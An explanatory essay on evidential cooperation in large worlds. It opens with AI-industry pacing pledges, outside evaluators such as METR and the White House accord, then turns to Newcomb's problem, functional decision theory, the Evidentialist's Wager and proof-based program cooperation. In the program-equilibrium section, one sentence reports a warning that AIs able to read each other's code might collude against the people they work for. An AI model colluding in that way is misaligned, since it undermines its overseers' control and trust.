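Anthropic began keeping its promise in October. It gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

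Before that, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Publication matters a great deal for matching pledges, because a rival learns nothing from an inspector who finds a breach but isn't allowed to report it. The value of d in the model therefore depends on publishing rights as well as access. The companies also choose their reviewers, which raises doubts about the reviewers' independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, had less access than METR and needed the company's approval to publish.

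In mid-October, OpenAI had still only promised a matching step, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By early December, Zvi judged that both companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in, but neither had given them an employee's full access. He thought the companies had found this expensive and awkward because they had to protect their intellectual property.

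Some information did become public. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Rivals and regulators would need such measurements to set a limit on pace or notice when someone had broken it.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees the process. The executives committed their companies to this whether or not it became law.

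The accord has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so outsiders may find it hard to compare companies' audits.

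The accord's main limitation in a race is that it doesn't restrict pace. A company could set up all four of its layers, which deal with controls and audits, and still develop AI as fast as it liked. If the companies carry out the layers well, the audits could supply some of the inspection that a later agreement on pace would need. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

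Audits also need consequences. Zvi supports compulsory risk reports and outside tests but doubts that either constrains companies much yet, because a company could write a report that meets the rules while ignoring their spirit. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps another as its own policy. Courts could also hold companies liable. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if they comply with AI legislation, but he and Zvi agree that liability alone would not be enough.

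### The United States and China

Governments have made less progress with each other. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

A hotline works only if both countries take part, but neither has to give anything up or trust the other much. It is also useful without inspection, since a government that learns of one incident can protect itself even if it suspects there are others it hasn't been told about. A limit on the pace of development would be much harder to agree on. Amodei acknowledges that compliance would be difficult to verify, and The Indian Express reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United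 States and its allies. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement.

Chinese views of an AI slowdown are not uniformly hostile. Sheehan and Zhuang, in Carnegie's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describe official pushback alongside scepticism among technology and policy communities, and compare that scepticism to reactions in the United States. Similar doubts in both countries do not mean that the two governments' decisions are correlated. Each government also has diplomats and intelligence agencies to find out what the other is doing, and its own choice would probably add little to what it learns from them.

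### How far one company went alone

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment it might extend. It had also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

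Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level of capability, and he calls this assumption optimistic. If the waits simply added up, 14 days per generation would delay that point by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

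Anthropic's own wait is thus less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company in the first payoff table would behave similarly, taking a small step alone and leaving the costly part until its rivals had to do it too. Amodei may have other reasons for starting small, but the gap between the two waits is a good argument for a binding rule.

Verification was a problem here as well. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Evaluators inside the company could in principle check both the timing and the exemptions if they had the necessary access and could publish what they found.

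The same critic still believes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law written to protect investors made a claim about AI development more credible, without an inspector or a theory about how similar companies reason.

### What the rivals are competing for

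Ordinary agreements also suit these contests because the rivals are companies that want customers and governments that want security. The argument for evidential cooperation applies most strongly to what Finnveden calls universe-wide values. A person has such values if she would let her effect on places beyond our reach decide what she did, provided that effect was large enough. Wanting customers or security does not fit this description. Finnveden doubts that evidential cooperation matters much to these rivalries because he does not see them as contests between universe-wide values.

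His own preference about who wins may depend on the risk of catastrophe and on which contestant is more likely to help create a society with reasonably impartial values and the philosophical skill to act on them. Someone who had never heard of evidential cooperation could judge the contestants the same way and support inspections and treaties for the same reasons.

Some people may still be determined to spread one set of values across the universe, or to gain power personally for impartial ends. Finnveden thinks evidential cooperation should make them more willing to serve other people's universe-wide values too. If the head of an AI company had such aims, the argument could change what he would do if he won. But his rivals could not inspect his reasoning, so they would still want the pledge and the evaluators.

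## Is evidence about distant agents a reason to act?

If the head of an AI company wanted to spread his values across the universe, evidential cooperation could change his plans only if he took his own choice as evidence of what distant agents would choose, and considered that evidence a reason to act. Causal decision theorists don't consider it a reason, because nothing we do affects agents beyond our reach. On their view, the case for evidential cooperation fails however large the universe is and however similar its inhabitants are. Philosophers have mostly debated this question through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between two boxes.

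### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

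| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that her forecast is right, whichever choice you make. An evidential decision theorist expects $1,000,000p from taking one box and $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p) from taking both. Taking one box is better when p is above 50.05%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But she needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the possible $1,000,000 is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000.

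The near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma face the same problem, since each one's move is evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it. In evidential cooperation, the help that distant agents may give corresponds to the million, and what an agent gives up to help them corresponds to the $1,000. A weak correlation with a great many agents can be enough reason to help them, just as a poor predictor can be enough reason to leave the $1,000, because the possible gain is much larger than the sacrifice.

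### Dominance, and the wealth of one-boxers

Causal decision theorists point out that the predictor has already either put the million in or left it out. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Taking both is $1,000 better either way, so it dominates taking one.

A dominance argument can fail when the choice affects which outcome occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He forgets that studying makes him more likely to pass. The argument for taking both boxes doesn't have this flaw, because taking one box doesn't put any money in it. If q is the probability that the million is there, a causal theorist values one box at $1,000,000q and both at $1,000 more, whatever q is. An evidential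 theorist uses a high q for one box and a low q for two. They agree about how the predictor works, but disagree about whether q should vary with the choice when the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

One-boxers reply that they end up richer. If fifty people take one box and fifty take both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the one-boxers average about $990,000 each and the two-boxers about $11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They say the two-boxers chose well but had worse options, since nearly all of them could have had at most $1,000, which they took. Nearly all the one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, but settled for $1,000,000.

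I find this answer harder to dismiss when both boxes are transparent.

Suppose the boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both prizes. Most people who take one box still leave with a million, and most who take both leave with $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both is still rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more. Evidential theorists have to agree, since their choice is no longer evidence about contents they can see. They too will usually end up poorer than people who take one box, so they can't defend their theory on the grounds that its followers end up richer.

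Causal theorists can also concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor should try to become a person who takes one box, because his character will influence the predictor's forecast. This concession doesn't extend to evidential cooperation. Distant agents can't observe our characters, so becoming more cooperative doesn't cause any of them to cooperate.

### Smoking and the tickle

The best-known objection to evidential decision theory is a case in which a brain lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 80% of smokers have the lesion but only 20% of non-smokers do, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer. A woman values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 100. If she treats her choice as evidence of whether she has the lesion, smoking has an expected value of 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining has one of −20, so she abstains.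 But abstaining can't remove a lesion, so she has given up a harmless pleasure only to avoid evidence that she has one.

Evidential theorists often reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which the woman can notice before she decides. Suppose that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once she notices her craving, smoking has an expected value of −79 and abstaining −80, so she smokes. The defence fails if the lesion influences her choice in some way she can't detect.

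The tickle defence also weakens some arguments for evidential cooperation. In Hofstadter's experiment, Scott Buresh had already predicted the others' choices from his own inclination to cooperate, so he learned little more about them from his actual choice. If distant agents resemble us mainly in temperament, a person who notices her own generous impulse has already learned most of what she could learn about them from her choice. Her choice gives her much more evidence only if they reason as she does, because she doesn't know the conclusion of her reasoning until she reaches it, as with the two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13.

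### Functional decision theory and the bomb

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) aim for a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Besides causal links, their theory counts only those that come from a shared procedure. As *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains, if you correctly predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and the calculator's output both depend on the same addition, though neither affects the other. If Newcomb's predictor made her forecast by working through your decision procedure, her forecast and your choice both depend on that procedure, so you should take one box. The lesion doesn't work through anyone's decision procedure, so the woman should smoke.

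Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that functional decision theory does better than both rival theories in a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying neither causes his rescue nor gives him new evidence about it, so a selfish man who follows either rival theory keeps his money. A driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert. If he follows functional decision theory instead, she takes him to town because she predicts that he will pay.

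William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another. In his Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, even though doing so will kill you.

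Its defenders accept this. A person who always takes the left-hand box will find a bomb in it only if the predictor errs. Even if he values his life at a trillion dollars, that risk costs him a trillionth of a dollar in expectation, whereas always taking the right-hand box costs $100. But the person in MacAskill's case can see the bomb, and is no longer choosing a policy for all the situations he might have faced. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between people with firmly held intuitions.

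Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for evidential cooperation. He argues that functional decision theory does not recommend taking only one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might forecast people's choices accurately from where they grew up, without modelling how anyone reasons. He also finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor's method could determine whether she counts as running your decision procedure, and so whether the theory recommends leaving $1,000 behind. Distant agents raise the same difficulty, since few of them will reason exactly as we do. A functional decision theorist therefore has a reason to cooperate with them only if reasoning in a partly similar way is enough.

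### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. These figures cover 1,071 people. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

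Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The public may lean the other way. When *Scientific American* asked its readers in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 who replied would have taken one box, though they were not a random sample.

The survey had no question about distant agents, and someone can choose one box on the basis of either evidential or functional decision theory. Still, the experts are divided enough that an outsider shouldn't be close to certain that causal decision theory is right. One argument starts from that uncertainty and concludes that even people who favour causal decision theory should often act against it.

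### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should usually act on the evidential theory, even if she thinks the causal one is much more likely. If many agents' choices are correlated with hers, the stakes are much higher under the evidential theory but unchanged under the causal one.

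Their main example replaces the money with doses of a cure, each of which saves a life. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected you to take only Box B, and none otherwise. On the evidential theory, taking only Box B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both boxes saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On the causal theory, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only Box B.

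Suppose you give the evidential theory only a 1% chance of being right, and you weight each theory's stakes by its probability. Taking one box then has 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in its favour, and taking both has 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so you should take both. Now suppose that 1,025 other agents face the same choice, and that if you take one box, each of them is one percentage point more likely to do so. Each agent adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, which rise from 8.8 to 99. Weighted by 1%, that is 0.99, so the two options are equally good. With more agents than that, you should take one box.

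The same method applies to the galaxy owner whose choice was weakly linked to those of a million distant agents. Moving a dollar to the consensus good gained her about 10 and cost her 1, so she is ahead by about 9 if the evidential theory is right and behind by almost 1 if the causal theory is right. She should move the dollar if she gives the evidential theory more than about a 10% chance of being right. With a hundred million such agents, about 0.1% would be enough.

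MacAskill and colleagues argue that a sensible person takes her uncertainty about the theories into account, rather than simply following whichever one is correct. They imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that contains the correct decision theory. Both theories imply that buying it is a waste of money, since a person who follows either one already knows which boxes to take. Yet with several lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it.

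### Comparing the stakes

The wager needs a common scale for the two theories, and similar comparisons cause problems in ethics. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians want to maximise the average. If we set the scale so that the two views agree about a world with one person, then in a world of a million people, an extra unit of welfare for each person counts a million times as much on the total view as on the average view. Anyone unsure which view is right would almost always have to follow the total view, merely because of how we set the scale. The wager may favour the evidential theory for the same reason.

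MacAskill and colleagues answer that the two decision theories disagree only about which probabilities to use. Both can value a saved life equally, which gives them a common scale. This scale doesn't always favour the evidential theory. In another of their examples, you can take $10,000 for charity together with a box that may contain $20,000, or take only the box. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your charity's work. The twin doesn't change the causal stakes, which are $10,000, but he halves the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

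This is a good answer for someone with a settled view of what outcomes are worth. A deeper problem is that weighting theories by their probability is itself a theory of how to choose. Someone might reject it and follow whichever decision theory she thinks most likely to be right. If she is unsure which of these two approaches to use, she needs a further theory to decide, and so on without end. The paper calls this a major challenge and assumes that somebody will solve it.

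### Very small probabilities

In an infinite universe, the wager may require someone to follow the evidential theory if she gives it any probability above zero, even one in a billion. MacAskill and colleagues compare options by adding up their expected value over larger and larger regions centred on the person choosing. If each region contains more agents who tend to choose as she does than agents who tend to do the opposite, the evidential stakes grow without limit, while the causal stakes stay the same.

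If sufficiently large stakes can outweigh any doubt, we could end up acting on a theory that almost nobody believes, and another unlikely theory with even larger stakes might imply that we should do the opposite. Many people would take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. The large number of distant agents doesn't solve this problem, because if causal decision theory is right, all the supposed gains disappear together.

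One could ignore any theory with less than, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The cut-off would be arbitrary, but it would block the extreme version of the wager and not the moderate one. A galaxy owner who gives the evidential theory a 20% chance isn't relying on a tiny probability. If she accepts the method of weighting theories, she has a reason to move her dollar, provided her choices are linked to those of a million others.

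### What a causal theorist can accept

Causal decision theorists can support cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when the players are programs that read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in 2004. In a program equilibrium, neither designer can do better by changing only their own program.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes the simplest example, a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Suppose the other designer has submitted this program, and the payoffs are the same as they were for the near-copies. If you submit it too, you get $3. If you submit anything else, the other program defects and you get at most $1. A causal theorist can accept this reasoning because the code you submit causes the other program's response. But a stray comment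 in one program's code would make both defect.

Programs that look for proofs of each other's cooperation avoid this problem. In the version that Barasz and colleagues published in 2014, they could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use it to analyse a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In simplified form, it looks like this:

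```
1  DUPOC(their_code):
2      if find_proof("they cooperate with DUPOC", limit = k):
3          return COOPERATE
4      else:
5          return DEFECT
```

Line 1 gives the program its only input, the text of the other program. Without running the other program, line 2 checks whether any string of up to k characters is a valid proof that it will cooperate with DUPOC. If the search finds a proof, line 3 makes DUPOC cooperate. Otherwise, lines 4 and 5 make it defect. The search can fail either because the other program will defect or because no proof of its cooperation fits within the limit.

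Like the earlier proof-searching programs, DUPOC can't be exploited. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues put this case to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If they did verify it, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and DUPOC cooperates once it has verified that. So the sentence is true. This reasoning can be written out as a proof of the sentence, and when k is large the programs can find a proof of cooperation within their limit, so they cooperate.

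A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect seems friendlier but does worse. Two copies of it defect against each other because the prediction of defection fulfils itself. The developers' matching pledge, to pace if the other is verifiably pacing and race otherwise, has the same form as DUPOC.

These results are still far from practical use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that researchers have checked this kind of cooperation by computer, but it is still unknown how long the proofs must be. He also warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could see their opponents' code, analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

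The old disagreement also returns when the programs act. Suppose two of them run in separate rooms, and one has proved that the other will cooperate. Printing "defect" now would have no effect on the other program, so a causal theorist might call cooperating a mistake. Critch replies that it is logically impossible for the program to defect while the other cooperates. A causal theorist can avoid the dispute by judging only the designer's choice, which causally affects what the other program reads.

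That approach doesn't work with distant agents, because they will never receive our code, so nothing we write into an AI can cause them to cooperate. Even if they could predict what we would write, writing it would not affect their prediction. A causal theorist can therefore build programs that cooperate with others on Earth and still see no reason to give up anything for distant agents.

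## How closely are decisions linked across different values?

Rejecting causal decision theory does not commit anyone to evidential cooperation. A person can treat her own choice as evidence about what distant agents will choose and still have no reason to act differently, if the agents whose choices are correlated with hers mostly want what she already wants.

### When like-minded agents cancel the gain

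Forethought's test, m × T > S, compares her influence over agents who would fund the consensus good (T, weighted by the relative value m she puts on that good) with her influence over those who share her idiosyncratic good (S). The condition for moving a dollar can also be written as

S/T < m.

The share of her influence that falls on like-minded agents must therefore be smaller than m. The galaxy owner had m = 1/1000 and T of about 10,000, so S has to stay below 10. If everyone correlated with her wanted the same simulations, S would equal T, and she would expect to lose 10,000 and gain 10 by moving a dollar. If only a hundredth of her influence fell on like-minded agents, she would still expect to lose 100 and gain 10.

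The sole ruler's margin is even smaller. With a trillion distant rulers each one percentage point more likely to choose as she did, m × T was only 2, while S was 1. If just a hundred of those rulers shared her idiosyncratic good, S would rise to 2 and she would gain nothing by moving the dollar.

The galaxy owner's choice may also be weaker evidence about agents with other values than about like-minded ones. The table shows how many agents with other values there must be for each like-minded one before she should move her dollar. It assumes that they all value the consensus good and that the universe is large enough for her own dollar to make little difference.

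| Strength of the link to agents with other values, relative to like-minded ones | Agents with other values required per like-minded agent |
|---|---|
| Equal | 999 |
| A tenth | 9,990 |
| A hundredth | 99,900 |
| No link | No number is enough |

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred work through a different bargain, in which cooperators help everyone's values at once. Their example has a million agents, 10,000 of whom, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for their own values or produce $3 to be split equally among all million agents' values. Your choice makes each like-minded agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to make the same choice, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

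If you take the dollar, about 20 agents who share your values do too, and your values get about $21. If you cooperate, your values get only 3 cents from each cooperator, but you can expect about 990 extra cooperators with other values. Your values then get about $30, nearly all of it from agents who do not share them.

In this example, the link to agents with other values is half as strong as the link to like-minded ones. If it were only about a third as strong, the advantage of cooperating would disappear. At a tenth, cooperating would yield about $7 for your values, and taking the dollar would yield $21. Halving every link would barely change the comparison, because in a very large population it depends on the ratio between the two kinds of link. Nguyen and Aldred call that ratio "highly contested". Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperating the better choice, but the two take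 no joint position.

They also point out that the agents most closely linked to us may have the least to offer. Near-copies of us in other branches of a quantum multiverse already do roughly what we want. A misaligned superintelligence could do far more for our values, but we may learn almost nothing from our own choices about what it will do.

### Why shared reasoning might come with shared values

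In *Conditions for superrationality-motivated cooperation*, Jim Buhler describes what must be true of two players for one's choice to be evidence about the other's. They need compatible decision theories, since someone who defects on causal grounds will not mirror someone who cooperates on evidential grounds. They must also form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Otherwise, two evidential decision theorists could still choose differently, because one might conclude that their choices are linked while the other concludes that they are not.

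One reader objected that only the players' beliefs should matter, not how they came by them. If Alice and Bob reach the same beliefs by completely different routes, use the same decision procedure, and believe all this about each other, it seems that both should cooperate. Buhler replied that Alice's belief in a link could be false. Bob might be a program that always cooperates, so she could defect without changing what he does. But such a program doesn't use Alice's decision procedure, so this reply changes the example. The reader granted that, in practice, people usually need similar ways of thinking and similar evidence to reach the same beliefs.

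In a June 2023 essay, Buhler argued that these requirements make correlation much rarer and more fragile than supporters of evidential cooperation assume. He imagines telling Alice the same fact on two different days. What she concludes from it might depend on her mood, or on the status or tone of voice of whoever tells her. Even two versions of Alice might therefore not make the same choice.

If the requirements are that strict, the agents who meet them are unlikely to be a random sample of the agents in the universe. Buhler compares them to animal species. Two animals that look and behave alike usually share an ancestor, and separate lineages only occasionally arrive at the same form. Similarly, an agent who forms beliefs as Alice does probably has a history like hers, and people with similar histories tend to have similar values, so S would be close to T.

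Some agents correlated with Alice might have different values, but Buhler doubts that she could identify those values. These agents would have had to come to reason like her by some narrow path, so they would probably not be typical evidential cooperators. If she served the values that seemed most common among evidential cooperators, she might be helping agents whose choices have no connection with hers. He thinks she would be more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from the trade. He therefore thinks she should assume by default that evidential cooperation changes nothing, and he doubts that anyone will find good evidence to the contrary.

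The fragility of the links does not establish this on its own. If a change of mood can break the link between Alice and an alien, it can also break the link between Alice and someone who shares her values, and the test depends on the ratio between the two kinds of link. The comparison with species is a stronger objection because it gives a reason to expect more links between like-minded agents, but Buhler does not estimate how many more. For simplicity, he also treats two decisions as either linked or not, which leaves out the weak links that evidential cooperation mostly relies on. When he eventually published the essay, he warned that he no longer agreed with all of it.

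His doubt about unknown values matters less for consensus goods than for a general compromise. A galaxy owner who funds flourishing civilisations needs to know only that the agents correlated with her would value them. The danger for her is that too many of those agents also want her simulations.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea can guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Buhler considers his own essay superseded by DiGiovanni's, which he says makes the same case better. The conclusion can hold even if decisions are linked across different values. In Nguyen and Aldred's example,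 cooperation would be a mistake if that link were less than a third as strong as the link between agents who share values. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since written that his argument basically holds up, but that he does not consider it very important compared with other topics.

### Correlations that nobody can check

Buhler assumes that whether two agents' decisions are linked does not depend on what anyone believes about them. Martín Soto, who has also written about acausal trade, argues that such a correlation exists only in the model of whoever is reasoning about it.

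Soto imagines two programs, Alice and Bob, that have each other's source code but are too complex to predict each other in full. Alice notices that their structures are similar, so she becomes more confident that they will produce the same output. But mathematics already determines what each program will do. If Alice's code outputs "cooperate", it could never have output anything else, and no calculation can show what Bob would have done if Alice's output had been different. Soto compares this to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9.

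A program can detect its bad predictions about real mathematics by checking them. But when it predicts what would happen under several conditions, it can check only the prediction whose condition comes true. Two programs could therefore be equally good at mathematics and still reach different conclusions about how closely their decisions are linked.

Such a disagreement can prevent cooperation between programs that both want it. Suppose Alice considers committing to cooperate, but predicts that Bob would respond badly and drops the idea. If Bob would in fact have cooperated, both lose. But because Alice never made the commitment, no prediction has been shown to be false, and neither program has a reason to revise its methods. Alice could sometimes commit at random, which might reveal that Bob would cooperate, but such experiments could also disrupt cooperation that was already working. With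 distant agents, she could not learn from experiments at all, because she would never observe the results.

Soto is mildly optimistic that superintelligences will coordinate. He expects them to converge on similar ways of thinking about other programs, and puts the chance that differences in this thinking prevent coordination at 20%. For this estimate, he assumes that coordination is their only goal and leaves out commitment races.

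People today are in a worse position. Suppose one person thinks her choices provide half as much evidence about agents with other values as about like-minded agents, and another thinks they provide a hundredth as much. In the galaxy owner's case, the first needs about 2,000 agents with other values for every like-minded one, and the second needs about 100,000. Neither could run an experiment that would change the other's mind. A precise figure for T or S therefore mostly reflects its author's intuition, though some estimates are more reasonable than others because some similarities are plainly more relevant.

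### The case for links across values

Oesterheld bases his argument on agents who make decisions in similar ways, and he holds that how an agent makes decisions puts little limit on what it wants. The sadists in his example had every reason to cooperate with each other, and they remained sadists. Buhler can agree that, as the example shows, the same reasoning can serve almost any values, because his objection is about how often particular values and ways of making decisions occur together in practice. Similarly, most people who speak Icelandic have a similar background, even though almost anyone could learn it.

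Supporters therefore need a reason to expect agents with different histories to reason alike. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that reasoning tends to converge. Agents should move towards the correct way to reason if there is one. Even if there isn't, some ways of reasoning work better than others, and successful agents will tend to use them. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren got the same answer to their division because arithmetic allows only one, and they would have done so whatever their preferences. Evolution offers some support too. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, because few other designs form a sharp image. It is uncertain whether decision theory resembles arithmetic in this way, since human experts who have studied the same problems for decades still disagree.

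Agents in very different circumstances also need a decision in common. A human deciding how to use a galaxy and an alien deciding how to programme its successors have no options in common. Nguyen and Aldred reply that both can see themselves as facing the more abstract choice of whether to commit to helping other agents who reason this way. This choice depends less on an agent's particular values, so it may link a wider range of agents, but they acknowledge that their reasoning is contested.

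Finnveden weighed similar considerations to estimate that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his. He had in mind two groups concerned with the long-term future, one that mainly wants to bring about good things and one that mainly wants to prevent suffering. The argument for helping the other group's values is much the same whichever group a person starts in, which suggests that her decision is about equally good evidence of what people in either group will decide. Finnveden also knows of people in both groups who have thought about evidential cooperation in similar ways.

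Against this, he considers that a decision may be especially informative about very similar people in very similar situations, and that shared values may be part of that similarity. He concludes that his choices are somewhat weaker evidence about people with different values, but not hugely weaker. Allowing for his uncertainty, he sets a lower bound of 10%, which is a considered guess not based on measurements.

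The guess also applies only to human values. Finnveden would be surprised if evidential cooperation gave us reason to weigh the values of random aliens more than half as heavily as our own.

Whether a link of 10% is enough depends on what is at stake. If each of Finnveden's two groups had one person, it would be a reason to accept a small loss to give the other side a large benefit. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, however, a cooperator would have to produce about $9.60 for everyone's values, instead of $3, for each dollar she gave up. The galaxy owner would need 9,990 agents with other values for each like-minded one. Oesterheld is more optimistic about the total gain. He estimates that if everyone in his position practised evidential cooperation, it would be worth as much to him as multiplying the resources of those among them who share his values by 1.5 to 5.

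Someone unsure whether Oesterheld or Buhler is right may still have a reason to cooperate. Suppose the galaxy owner thinks that a million agents value the consensus good and that a hundred of them also want her simulations. If Oesterheld is right, her choice makes each of the million one percentage point more likely to choose the same. T is then about 10,000 and S is 2, so moving a dollar gains her 10 and loses her 2. If Buhler is right, her choice influences only the hundred, so T and S are both 2, and she loses almost 2 while gaining almost nothing. She should move the dollar if she gives Oesterheld's view more than about a 20% chance.

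This works only because so few agents share her idiosyncratic good. If she also had the hundred exact copies from the earlier example, moving the dollar would be a loss on either view, including Oesterheld's.

### What an infinite universe does to the ratio

Enlarging the universe leaves the ratio of T to S about the same. But if the universe is infinite, T and S are both likely to be infinite too, so their ratio is undefined.

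For example, suppose there are infinitely many like-minded agents and infinitely many others who value only the consensus good, and that the galaxy owner's choice is equally good evidence about all of them. T would seem to be 1,001 times S if she listed a thousand of the others after each like-minded agent, but only twice S if she listed one after each. Both lists would include everyone, so her decision would depend on the order in which she counted.

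One solution is to count by location, as MacAskill and colleagues did for their wager, and see whether the ratio settles as the region around her grows. If the universe has a similar mix of agents everywhere, it will settle at the ratio she would find in any large finite region, and the earlier calculations still apply. Other methods discount distant or complicated possibilities, or use number systems that distinguish between sizes of infinity. None of these methods is fully satisfactory, but the difficulty also arises outside evidential cooperation, in much simpler choices. For example, if she has infinitely many copies, a gain of $1 for each and a gain of $2 for each have the same infinite total in ordinary arithmetic.

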